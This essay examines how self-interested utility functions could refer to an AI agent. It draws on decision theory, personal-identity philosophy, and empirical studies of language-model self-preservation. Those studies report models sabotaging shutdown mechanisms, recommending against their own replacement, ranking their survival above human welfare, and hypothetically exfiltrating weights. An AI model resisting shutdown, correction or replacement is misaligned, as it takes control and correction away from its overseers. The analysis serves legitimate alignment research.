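A perception-based agent refuses to pay because it now knows that it isn't in the history where it could receive the 10,000 dollars. A narrowing agent refuses because it no longer cares about the version of itself that would have seen heads. Readers of Dai's post disagreed about whether AIXI would refuse, since it isn't clear how anyone would explain the game to it. A simplified AIXI with only two hypotheses, heads and tails, refuses because after tails it gives heads a probability of 0.

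Counterfactual mugging isn't a good test of selfishness, though, because unselfish agents can fail it too. If Omega deals in paperclips instead of dollars, Clippy also has a reason to agree in advance and to refuse after tails, provided it updates its probabilities in the normal way. Yet Clippy's utility function never changes and doesn't mention Clippy. The copying case is a better test because the other copy really exists, so an agent that cared equally about both would give even after updating on everything it had seen.

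Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent with a utility function over its own histories has no reason to change that function. This is compatible with Dai's claim about perception-based agents because the theorem assumes that an agent's beliefs about what it will perceive don't depend on how it has modified itself. In Dai's examples, those beliefs do depend on self-modification, because what the agent gets in one history depends on what it would do in another. Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails, and the copy without a choice gets 2 units or nothing depending on what the same program does in the other room. So an agent can gain by rewriting itself even if it judges the results entirely by its present utility function.

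### Deciding as if one had seen nothing

Dai's own decision theory, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), tells the agent to pay Omega. He proposed it in 2009. Roughly, a UDT agent does whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to doing, had it considered the situation in advance. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, write the first version, UDT 1.0, as

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; E_p\big[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big]$$

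A *policy* π* assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. When the agent observes o, it picks the available action a that would give the highest expected utility u if a were its policy's response to o. It calculates this with its *prior* p, the probabilities it had before observing anything, so even after seeing tails, it still gives heads a weight of 0.5. Paying then has an expected utility of 4,950 dollars, so the agent pays.

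UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses either a green or a red button on each of two tries. The experimenter erases its memory of the first press but tells it which try it is on. Two greens pay 10 dollars, two reds pay 5, and one of each pays nothing. If the agent believes it will probably press red on the other try, it presses red on this one too. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once and presses green twice.

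An updateless agent can still use evidence. In one of Demski and colleagues' examples, the coin may be biased, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses first. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT 1.1 uses them to estimate the odds. If Omega's prediction instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT 1.1 ignores them.

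In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) find UDT promising but concede that it doesn't fully solve the problem of decision-making. One difficulty for any real agent is where its prior comes from. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent's beliefs can be almost anything before it has had time to think, so it is questionable whether it should honour the commitments it would have made then.

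UDT poses a further difficulty for a selfish agent because it evaluates policies from a standpoint where the agent has not yet observed who it is. A utility function that rewards "my" survival is then ambiguous about whose survival counts. Someone has to settle this before the agent can use UDT, and there is more than one way to do so.

### Sleeping Beauty and Snow White

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, explains the difficulty with two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong". Their preferences are the same when stated with the pronoun "my", but differ when we replace the pronoun with its *referent*, the country each of them means. Selfish copies likewise each want everything for "me" but disagree about who should get it.

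Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit its later copies to a decision, unless they won't remember the commitment or will have different preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, so he can't use this assumption to work out what they should do. Instead, he compares their possible gains with those of other agents who face the same choice.

His example is a variant of the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. A machine tosses a fair coin. On tails it creates two people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, who are identical apart from their names and live in identical rooms. On heads it creates only one of them, with an equal chance of either. Everyone it creates may buy a coupon that pays 1 pound if the coin landed tails. Neither woman can tell from her room how the coin landed, and since they think alike, they make the same decision.

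How much should a selfish Sleeping Beauty pay? According to Armstrong, this depends on the kind of selfishness. If she is *physically selfish*, she cares only about Sleeping Beauty, so a world with only Snow White in it is worth nothing to her. If she is *psychologically selfish*, she cares about whichever of them exists on heads, because that person is psychologically identical to her, but on tails she still cares only about Sleeping Beauty. These are her gains if both women would pay a price of X pounds:

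| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −X | −X |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −X |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − X | 1 − X |

The physically selfish Beauty expects to gain −X/4 + (1 − X)/2, so she should buy at any price below two thirds of a pound. The psychologically selfish Beauty expects to gain −X/2 + (1 − X)/2, so she should pay no more than half a pound. The two Beauties have the same evidence and agree about the coin. In a footnote, Armstrong infers that "selfishness is not a stable concept", because agents that can change their definition of selfishness will have a motive to change it.

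*Anthropic decision theory* (ADT), which Armstrong describes as a version of UDT for such problems, also covers agents that aren't identical. It relies on *linkings*, which are restrictions on the decisions that two agents could jointly reach, such as "we will both decide the same way". A linking is self-confirming if believing it will lead the agents to make it true. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises its expected utility given that linking, using the probabilities an outsider would give to the possible worlds.

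Armstrong doesn't discuss Dai's copies, but ADT seems to solve their problem if a coin toss decides which copy chooses. Both can accept the linking "we will follow the same policy". To an outsider, each copy is equally likely to be the one that chooses, so each expects 1 unit from a policy of giving and 0.5 from a policy of taking. The copy that wins the toss therefore gives, though it is as selfish as before, so changing an agent's decision rule can lead to the same behavior as changing its values.

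It can't do so in every case. When copies A and B voted on which of them the operator would delete, exactly one would survive however they voted, so a linking gives them nothing to share. Even where there is something to share, agents that aren't identical may disagree about how to divide it, and Armstrong says ADT is incomplete without an agreed method.

### Freezing, rewinding and pointing

Dai describes two ways a narrowing agent could rewrite its values. It can *freeze* them by turning itself into a fixed-description agent that will always want what it wants now, or it can *rewind* them to what they were before its observations changed them.

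Dai argues that an AI that used its own decision theory to assess its values would freeze them, because doing so serves its current values. The machine that has read the number 17 would always protect machine 17. The other 999 machines would each protect themselves too, so all of them would remain rivals. If they all rewound their values to the moment before they read their numbers, each would again care about all thousand machines. Dai points out that anyone who rewinds their values to before their first observation is no longer selfish.

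The result depends on when the agent freezes its values. An agent that freezes them just before an operator copies it will care about both copies. If it waits until afterwards, each copy will freeze values that make it care only about itself, and it will be too late to get the better outcome in Dai's example.

Humans judge their values by more than a decision theory. Dai said that we also use something mysterious, which he called "normativity" or "philosophy". Using it, we could conclude that letting observations change what we care about was a mistake, and that we ought to undo the change. Or we might keep our unstable values and "irrational" decision theory because we would rather not have one that is too alien. Dai didn't know which to recommend. He suspected that selfishness may raise as many hard philosophical problems as altruism.

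In the discussion below the post, Nesov objected that an agent doesn't need a detailed description of itself, because it can use a pointer to whichever individual contains the goal. He compared this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where in its storage to find some data. The same number leads to different data on a computer with different files, but it still leads to the original data if someone moves the whole computer.

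This is a good answer to Dai's point about newborns, who could have such a pointer without knowing anything about themselves. It also shows why a pointer won't make the preference stable. When an operator copies the agent, the copy gets the pointer too, but the copy's pointer refers to the copy. To keep wanting what it wanted before, the agent would have to freeze its values by looking up what the pointer refers to while only one agent has it, and storing that instead.

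Another reader suggested that a narrowing agent could treat its selfish goal as something it doesn't fully know yet. It would then have no wish to lock in its best guess, just as an AI that is still learning what people value shouldn't lock in its first estimate. But learning what people value is useful because there is one answer to find, and Dai's two copies would find different answers. Before the copying, the agent would still expect 1 unit from giving and 0.5 from taking, so it would still want to bind the copy that chooses.

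### When an agent trusts its later self

Demski and colleagues study the conditions under which an agent would not modify itself. They say an agent *trusts* another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other given the opportunity. They treat an agent at two different moments as two agents, so the definition also applies to an agent and its later self.

Demski and colleagues' simplest theorem is about UDT 1.1. It assumes that a policy's utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. For every policy that involves rewriting oneself, there is another that produces the same behaviour without any rewriting. The assumption makes the two equally good, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, because an agent that has chosen all its responses in a single calculation has no later decisions left to trust.

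Demski and colleagues prove a similar result for UDT 1.0, which can decide as it goes along without knowing exactly what it will do later. This theorem needs five assumptions, some of them strong. Each self-modification may change the agent's response to only one observation, and it can't force further modifications. The agent must also be able to estimate the value of its later choice as accurately as if it already knew the choice. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They call all these results "mathematical sketches".

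In both theorems, the agent has a single utility function, whatever it observes. They therefore don't cover an agent whose preferences change when it learns which copy it is. They also don't cover final desires about modification, since an agent with such a desire cares about what happens inside it as well as how it behaves. Omohundro's agent, which wanted the utility function stored inside it to equal zero, would rewrite itself even if its outward behaviour stayed the same.

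### Is the unstable preference irrational?

In some cases, selfish copies are guaranteed to do worse than unselfish ones. Suppose each of Dai's two copies can either take 1 unit or give the other 2. If both take, each ends up with 1 unit, and if both give, each ends up with 2. One might conclude that a preference with this result is irrational.

But the copies are now in a prisoner's dilemma, which two strangers can also face. Each does better by looking after himself, whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither did. Philosophers usually conclude from the dilemma that selfish people have a reason to make binding agreements, and few conclude that it is irrational to care more about oneself than about a stranger.

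Unlike strangers, the copies come from a single agent that wanted both of them to give. Even so, it is unclear why that agent's preference should have authority over theirs. The original agent cared about both copies because it expected to become one or the other, and neither copy is in that position any longer. If the original agent can rewrite itself before the copying, it can impose its preference on the copies, but acting first doesn't make their preferences mistaken.

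So Dai's examples show that some selfish agents would rewrite their preferences, but not that those preferences are irrational. The examples apply to agents that expect someone to copy them or predict what they would do. If a lone robot knows it is S-17 and doesn't expect to be copied or predicted, it can replace "I" with "S-17" in its utility function without changing any of its choices.

An agent that rewrites itself before an operator copies it can still keep its concern for survival. Suppose the two copies will share a battery that can run one of them for two years. If they fight over it, they waste half of the charge and get six months each. If they toss a coin for it, the agent can expect one year of running, so before the copying it should rewrite itself to accept the result of the toss. The losing copy will then let the operator shut it down so that the other can run. If the operator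 tries to shut down both, they will still have a reason to resist.

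## What an AI system's "I" could refer to

In the battery example, the copy that loses the coin toss lets the operator shut it down. If it counts the other copy as itself, it has given up very little, because it goes on running in the machine next door. Otherwise, its choice could be described as a sacrifice. A centred utility function doesn't determine which description is right. It marks an individual i at a time t, but a desire to survive concerns what happens to i afterwards, and in software several later systems might count as i.

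The function therefore also needs a *continuation relation*, the rule for which later systems count as the same agent surviving. Write C(i, t; j, t′) when the system j at a later time t′ continues i as it was at t. A simple desire to survive until t′ is then

$$u(w,i,t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } C(i,t;\,j,t') \text{ for some system } j \text{ running in } w \text{ at } t'\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

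Two designers could use this formula and mark the same individual, yet build agents that want different things, because the designers chose different rules for C. Since the formula asks only for "some" continuation, an agent that is sure of having one gains nothing from another. If the designer counted continuations instead, the agent would want as many as it could get.

### What one deletion destroys

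Suppose a company runs a language model in thousands of conversations at once. Every running copy, or *instance*, uses the same *weights*, the numbers learned in training. The company then deletes one instance and the text of its conversation while the others keep running. Whether this counts as a death depends on what the system's "I" refers to.

If an AI system's "I" refers to the running process, deleting that process kills the agent. But the process is awkward to identify with. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) points out that a single conversation can move between many chips in different parts of the world. An agent that identified with the computation on particular chips might die in the middle of a sentence.

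The conversation is a better candidate in this respect because it can move between chips without harm. It ends when the operator deletes the text. The weights survive as long as anyone stores them, even if nothing is running. An agent that wants to keep *running* might still object to being stored without running, as a person might object to a coma. "I" could also refer to all the running copies together. Deleting the conversation removes one member of that group, which ends only when the last copy stops.

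Finally, "I" might refer to any running system with the same goals. This fits Bostrom's remark that software with no final desire to survive may have no preference about which program runs, as long as something shares its goals. Under this definition, an agent can survive its replacement by a completely different system, but it ceases to exist if engineers rewrite its goals, even if they change nothing else.

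| What "I" refers to | Operator deletes one instance and its conversation | Operator stops every instance but stores the weights and conversations | A new model with the same goals takes over, and the operator deletes the old weights and conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running process | Death | Death | Death |
| The conversation | Death | Survival | Death |
| The weights | Survival | Survival | Death |
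| All running copies of the weights | Survival | Death | Death |
| Any running system with the same goals | Survival, if other instances share its goals | Death, unless another system has them | Survival |

Most of these rules also need a limit on how much change they allow. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that receives updated weights, new standing instructions and new conversations. Suppose each update changes a random 5 per cent of the system. After twenty updates, about 36 per cent of the original ($0.95^{20}$) is left. If C requires at least half of the original to remain, the fourteenth update kills the agent, so an agent that doesn't want to die by modification would resist that update. If C accepts any chain of small changes, no update kills the agent, and it would resist none of them.

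### Parfit's division

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person can have what matters in survival without being identical to anyone in the future. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines that surgeons transplant each half of his brain into a different body. Both people who wake up seem to remember his life, have his character and believe they are him. If only one half had survived the operation, most of us would say that he had survived. But he can't be identical to both people, because they are different people, and there is no reason to pick one of them, so Parfit concludes that he is neither. Yet his relation to each of them contains everything it would have if the other transplant had failed. It would be odd to count two successes as a failure, so he thinks the division is about as good for him as ordinary survival.

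The same thing can happen to software without surgery. Suppose an operator pauses an instance, copies its complete state to a new machine and deletes the original, and the agent values this at 1, as surviving a move. If the operator instead copies the state to two machines, a utility function that requires a later system *identical* to the agent values the outcome at 0, by Parfit's reasoning. The agent then has a motive to wreck one of the machines before the copying starts. A designer can avoid this by writing the desire in terms of C, which, unlike identity, can hold between one earlier system and two later ones.

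Lewis defended the connection between identity and what matters by claiming that there were two people all along, who shared a body until the operation, and that each of them survives it. But this makes "I" ambiguous before the operation, because both people are speaking whenever the shared body says it.

Even if C connects the original to both copies, it needn't connect the copies to each other. That would explain why an agent might care about both of its future copies while each copy later cares only about itself, as in Dai's examples. But a designer could choose a looser rule that also connects the copies. Suppose the operator deletes one copy after it has run for ten minutes. The copy dies if C requires a later system to have developed from it, but if close resemblance is enough, it survives in its twin and loses only ten minutes of memories.

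### Goals that only I can achieve

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, approach this problem through legal liability. To deter an AI agent by penalising it, courts must know where one agent ends and the next begins. Arbel and colleagues propose counting agents by their goals, so that a collection of programs pursuing one coherent set of goals is a single agent.

To explain why, it describes identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart. Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, and the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one of them deters neither, and the law should treat them as one agent and punish both.

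By this standard, if all instances of Claude Opus 4.5 share the same goals, ending one conversation isn't a shutdown worth resisting, because the other instances can keep pursuing those goals. If each conversation has its own goals, based on what its user asked for, then ending it is a shutdown worth resisting.

Some goals are also *indexical*, meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. Someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it. Similarly, an AI system trained to be helpful might want the user to get help and also want to be the one who provides it. Arbel and colleagues argue that copies with indexical goals could be separate agents, and that the original might then not care whether the copies succeed. If so, a model that secretly copies its weights out of a laboratory hasn't necessarily escaped by its own standards. Anthropic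 has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because of the risk that models will try to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues argue that this commitment can reassure a model only if what is stored shares the model's goals.

Counting by goals works well when the goals concern the outside world, but it may be circular when the goals are indexical. To find out whether two instances share the goal "that I help the user", we need to know whether "I" covers both of them, which is what we were trying to establish by counting. Arbel and colleagues recognise this dependence, and their general method of identifying agents by their behaviour suggests a way around it. One could offer an instance the choice between running for another hour and letting a copy run for another ten. If it chooses the ten hours, it may regard the copy as its own continuation, or it may just be generous. A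 single choice can't distinguish these explanations, but generosity would be less likely if the system gave up hours for its copies and never for anyone else.

### Utility functions fitted to choices

Researchers have begun to measure what language models prefer, including what they prefer for themselves. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues had 23 models, 18 of them open-source, choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500. The outcomes included "You stop an attempt to shut you down", receiving a ceramic mug, and physicists discovering a new particle. Each model answered each question 20 times, half of them with the options in reverse order.

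They then fitted a utility function to the answers. Because models don't always give the same answer, each outcome x gets an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The fitted function predicted 92 per cent of GPT-4o's choices on pairs it hadn't been fitted to, compared with about 50 per cent for a program that answered at random. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have coherent values, and that some of them value their own existence above human well-being.

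A single function fits the answers so well that it is good evidence of consistency, but the fit doesn't show what the model takes "you" to mean. The sentence about stopping a shutdown is true at some places in a world and false at others, so its utility belongs to a centred outcome. But the sentence doesn't specify whether the shutdown attempt threatens one conversation or every copy of the weights. Asking about the same event with the model's name instead of "you" would also help. If a model that knew its own name gave the two versions different utilities, this would suggest that the pronoun matters to its preference.

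The numbers also depend on what the model is doing when someone asks. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 50 outcomes and five models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6). Each model chose between outcomes in five contexts: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video blog script, and with no such task.

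The overall order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but individual ranks and utility ratios were much less stable. Averaged over the models, about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the ratio of their utilities was 2.47 times as large in one context as in another. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked stopping an edit to its values above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts.

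Trhlik and colleagues list self-preservation among the least stable subjects, but in both Llama models and in Qwen, the outcomes concerning the model itself, such as stopping a shutdown or being replaced, kept the same order relative to each other in every context. The changes were mostly in how they ranked against other outcomes. In Claude and Mistral, the order itself changed. The rank correlation between the two contexts where the order differed most was 0.80 for Claude and 0.40 for Mistral.

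A change of context may affect who "you" refers to as well as what the model wants. A model writing a video script has to speak as the person who will deliver it, and that person has little to fear from an edit to an AI's values. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate changes in a model's preferences from changes in what it thinks its user expects. Their results still make it risky to treat a number fitted in one context as a measure of the model's general desire to survive.

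### One upgrade, two roles

A shutdown test always makes the model the system under threat, so it could resist simply because it prefers the system with its name. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) instead asked each model about the same decision from both sides.

In each of 1,000 generated scenarios, a company could replace its AI system with a new one that scored better on average across three to five standard tests, by up to 5 percentage points. Each model advised the company twice, once as the system in use and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times. The *self-preservation rate* is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when cast as the old system, and replacing it when cast as the new one.

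Let K be the world where the company keeps the old system and R the world where it replaces it. Like the opposite votes of copies A and B, the reversal requires a centred utility function, one with

$$u(K,\text{old})>u(R,\text{old}) \quad\text{and}\quad u(K,\text{new})<u(R,\text{new})$$

The scenarios don't name the systems, so the model can't be favouring a name, and only the word "you" connects the model to one of the systems. A reversal is therefore better evidence of a de se preference than resistance to shutdown is. But a reversal doesn't show that the preference is final, because each system might want to be chosen so that it can pursue its own goals.

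The test covered 23 models, none newer than 2025, and 13 of them had a rate above 40 per cent. The non-reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast had the highest rate, 77.7 per cent. GPT-5.2 had a rate of 61.3 per cent, although GPT-5.1 had only 20.3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, 3.5 per cent. Random answering alone doesn't explain these rates. A model that tossed a coin each time would score 25 per cent, but it would also argue against itself in both roles 25 per cent of the time. Qwen3-30B-Instruct had a rate of 76.6 per cent and argued against itself in 0.1 per cent of scenarios.

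Migliarini and colleagues also asked some models to judge the scenarios as outsiders. When the new system was only slightly better, the outside judge often kept the old one too, presumably because switching has drawbacks. But overall, models agreed with the outside judge much more when playing the replacement than when playing the system in use. So the reversals came mainly from a reluctance to be replaced.

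The most relevant results for the continuation relation come from Migliarini and colleagues, who added a sentence to the instructions for two versions of Qwen3-30B. One version reasons at length before it answers.

| Added to the instructions | Rate, Instruct version | Rate, Thinking version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.6% | 33.2% |
| The new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one | 67.9% | 16.7% |
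| The company will also ask the competitor and compare answers | 81.4% | 38.9% |
| This is an evaluation | 78.7% | 19.7% |
| Put the company's utility above your personal interests | 48.3% | 27.4% |
| Accept replacement | 32.1% | 3.2% |

Calling the new model a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered the rate in both the Instruct and Thinking versions, as we should expect if a model counts a retrained version as a continuation of itself. The Instruct version's rate fell by 8.7 points, well outside the variation of about 2 points between repeated runs. The Thinking version's rate fell further, but this is weaker evidence because its rate varied by about 15 points between runs. An adviser with no interest in surviving could also find such an upgrade easier to recommend, because a company has less trouble switching to a new version of software it already uses.

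When the trials used real names and published scores, models showed a similar preference for their own product lines. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Gemini 3 Pro as its replacement in 89 per cent of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27 per cent. Migliarini and colleagues can't tell whether such preferences come from what models learned about product families or from deliberate tuning by their developers.

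### What else could reverse the answer

Role-play could produce the whole effect. A lawyer can argue for a landlord or a tenant without having a de se preference about the lease. The prompts encouraged something similar by telling the model that it was the company's "incumbent" system or a "challenger". Some asked whether the company should "fight to retain" it. In one example, a model seemed to prepare a case as a lawyer would. It saw that the new system was better on every test and planned its answer: "I should mention stability, interpretability, and integration costs to argue for retention". The prompt hadn't mentioned any of these.

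The outside-judge condition can't rule out role-play because an outside judge has no side to argue for. A better control would have the model act as a sales representative for one system and then for the other. If its answers reversed just as often, the reversals in the original test would be little evidence of self-preservation.

More reasoning usually made reversals rarer. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8 per cent with little reasoning to 37.9 per cent with a lot, and the rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 85.6 per cent without its reasoning mode to 41.6 per cent with it. This fits role-play better than a stable desire to survive, since an agent with that desire would not see favouring itself as a mistake to correct when it thinks longer. But longer thinking might also help a model notice that someone is testing it.

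To check this, Migliarini and colleagues altered the internal activity of two models to make them less aware of being tested. If awareness had been suppressing self-preservation, the rates should have gone up. The rate barely changed in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, from 56.7 to 56.2 per cent, and it fell in the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B. Making Nemotron *more* aware lowered its rate to 39.9 per cent, so awareness can affect the rate even if it didn't distort that model's original result. They couldn't alter the Claude models in this way.

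A low rate is also ambiguous. In the trials with real names, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger, including some with worse published scores, in 51 to 100 per cent of trials. In the original test, it argued against itself in both roles in 23.7 per cent of scenarios. It may have no preference for its own survival, or it may defer to whatever change the company seems to be considering.

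### The only copy of you

Palisade Research, which ran the shutdown experiments with maths problems, also varied how it described the threatened system. According to Arbel and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when told to allow "the machine" to be shut down instead of "yourself", though the other models tested didn't show this effect. In another condition, the researchers told models that the computer held "the only copy of you" and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". This had a smaller effect but consistently increased resistance in the models that already resisted.

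Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. The reasoning is sound but limited. An agent that cared only about its own running process would lose just as much in a shutdown whether or not it had copies elsewhere. If an agent resists harder when told it has no other copies, it seems to value having them.

The added text gives the model two new pieces of information, that there are no other copies and that the shutdown is permanent. A model that cared only about its present process, not about copies, might have previously assumed that someone would restart it. Learning that the shutdown is permanent would then give it a reason to resist harder. One could separate these explanations by telling some models that copies exist and others that they don't, and by independently varying whether the shutdown is permanent.

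Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda raised a more basic objection, which Migliarini and colleagues mention, that the resistance may come from conflicting instructions rather than a goal of staying on. A model told to finish a set of problems and also to allow a shutdown can't always do both, and it may be unclear which instruction takes priority. This plausibly explains the basic rates of resistance, since clearer instructions removed most or all of it in several models. It explains less about the effect of the "only copy" text, which doesn't add another instruction. But such a dramatic warning could make the shutdown look like part of a puzzle the model is supposed to solve, in which case the increase in resistance would be weak evidence about what the model counts as itself.

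## Specifications that let the utility function refer to the agent

Before an agent exists, its designer can't run experiments to find out what it counts as itself, so the specification has to define which thing in the world is the agent and which later things count as its survival. This is difficult because real agents are *embedded*, meaning they are parts of the world they act on, and the laws of physics don't mark any part of the world as the agent.

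Theorists have worked out several ways to assign utility in such a world, mostly for other purposes. Of the four below, only infra-Bayesian physicalism explicitly defines a selfish agent, and that was not its main purpose.

### A pattern in a grid of cells

Caspar Oesterheld wanted a formal version of preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Such a theory has to identify who has preferences and what those preferences are. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2018) does this for *cellular automata*, which are roughly grids of cells whose states change step by step according to a fixed rule. The grid has no built-in agents, only *structures*, each of which assigns states to a finite set of cells.

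To find out what a structure wants, he asks which goal would best explain why somebody had chosen to put it there. A utility function u gives a number to each complete history of the grid. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that u is the goal of structure s at step i is

$$P(u \mid s@i) = \frac{P(s@i \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s@i)}$$

The prior P(u) can favour simple goals, and P(s@i | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with goal u would pick s at step i. Suppose there are only two possible goals, one that s survives the next ten steps and the other that it doesn't, and both have the same prior probability. If a chooser with the first goal would pick s with probability 0.1, and a chooser with the second would pick it with probability 0.001, then the probability that s has the first goal is 0.1/0.101, or about 99 per cent.

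Oesterheld includes the step number so that structures can have preferences about themselves. Suppose the same pattern occupies the same cells at step 100 and again at step 5,000. If the probabilities depended only on the pattern, both occurrences would have the same utility function. That function evaluates the whole history, so neither occurrence could care about its own survival without also caring about the other's. With the step number included, the first can want the pattern to be intact at step 110, and the second can want it to be intact at step 5,010. (Identical patterns in different places don't raise this problem, because the definition of a structure already specifies its cells.)

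The result has the same form as Turner's rule, which takes an individual and a time and returns preferences over complete worlds. "I am still running" becomes a function that rewards histories in which the structure still exists some steps after i. But a structure has to change its cells to compute anything. In Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, a small pattern called a glider also moves one cell diagonally every four steps, which makes it a new structure by Oesterheld's definition. The function therefore needs a rule for which later structures count as continuations of the original, and "I have not been modified" needs a further rule for which changes to the pattern matter. A designer could write both rules into u, but the formalism doesn't supply them.

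In a footnote, Oesterheld mentions the alternative of evaluating only the part of the history that starts when the structure comes into existence. Both occurrences could then share one utility function, such as one that rewards the pattern being intact after ten steps, because the ten steps would start at a different point for each. He objects that the past can depend on what an agent does now, as in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor has already filled a box or left it empty according to what it expects the agent to choose. An agent that ignores the past would ignore this dependence. The objection matters less for a desire not to be shut down, which concerns only what happens next.

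A more serious limitation is that no computer could carry out the full calculation. The formula is also the reverse of what a designer needs, because it derives desires from an existing structure. To build an agent with a particular desire, the designer would have to search for a structure from which the formula derives that desire.

### Finding the agent in a learned model

Hibbard wanted to stop agents from using a delusion box to feed themselves false observations. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes an agent that first learns a model of its environment and then computes utility from the model:

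$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\,u_q(h,z)$$

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model that best explains it, and z is a possible history of the model's internal states, including those the agent can't observe.

The designer can't write u_q directly without knowing which model the agent will learn. Instead, the designer writes a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent looks for something in its model that matches it. The specification could include John Smith's address, a physical description and photographs.

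In one of Hibbard's examples, a bit in the environment takes a new random value every four steps, and the agent gets utility 1 whenever its previous action matched the bit. An agent that watches the bit can predict it on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to replace its observations with invented ones, it loses track of the bit and averages 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

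To give S-17 a desire to survive, the designer could define its utility function as "1 when S-17 is running, and 0 otherwise". If the model gives S-17 a 90 per cent chance of running, the expected utility is 0.9. S-17 couldn't raise this number by faking a reassuring picture on its own camera, because an accurate model would include the faking.

The difficulty is finding S-17 in the model. Hibbard's framework leaves out the agent's physical implementation, although he thinks including it would be useful. If the model contains no S-17, the specification matches nothing, and the agent either fails or keeps searching. The model already represents the agent's inputs and outputs, so a designer could specify S-17 as the machine whose camera supplies these observations and whose motors carry out these actions. This would identify the agent without a name, as long as only one machine in the model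 fits.

Hibbard also proves that his agent won't choose to modify its policy or its utility function. The proof assumes that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement and that the environment can't read or write its program. The second assumption rules out an operator who edits the program, so the framework can't represent the kind of modification that an agent might want to avoid. To represent such an edit, the model would have to include the memory that stores the agent's program. The utility function could then compare the contents of that memory at different times.

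### When the agent's theory of the world changes

A specification that fits something in the agent's current model may fit nothing in a better model that the agent learns later. This is an *ontological crisis*, in which an agent's values refer to objects that are missing from its best theory of the world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel) gives the example of an agent that wants paperclips but could predict the world better by modelling it as quantum fields.

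One obvious repair is translation. If f takes each state in the new theory to the corresponding state in the old one, the agent can keep its values by setting

$$U_{\text{new}}(x) = U_{\text{old}}(f(x))$$

The remaining difficulty is choosing f. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* considers an agent that values gliders but doesn't assume it lives in the Game of Life. The agent treats its universe as an infinite string of 0s and 1s, decodes the string as a history of a grid, and values gliders where the cells obey the rules of the game. The post argues that the choice of decoding has only a limited effect on expected utility. A reader replied that finding the decoding is most of the work, and that someone could plausibly read a Game of Life into random noise.

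Kosoy and Appel worry about a different problem with translations. If each hypothesis about the world comes with its own translation f, then f already defines paperclips in terms of physics, so a strange law that mentions paperclips adds little to the length of the hypothesis's description. An agent that prefers simple hypotheses might then take seriously the idea that a constant of physics will double if all paperclips are red.

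Gliders at least have an exact definition. "Me" doesn't, and a better theory can take away that object too. Suppose S-17 thinks of itself as one program on one machine, and assigns utility 1 to S-17 running and 0 to S-17 not running. It then discovers that it is really three processes on three machines, which vote on every action. So far all three have always run together, but now the operator plans to stop one. S-17 could translate "S-17 is running" in several ways:

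| Translation | Three left | Two left | One left | None left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one process is running | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Most of the processes are running | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All the processes are running | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

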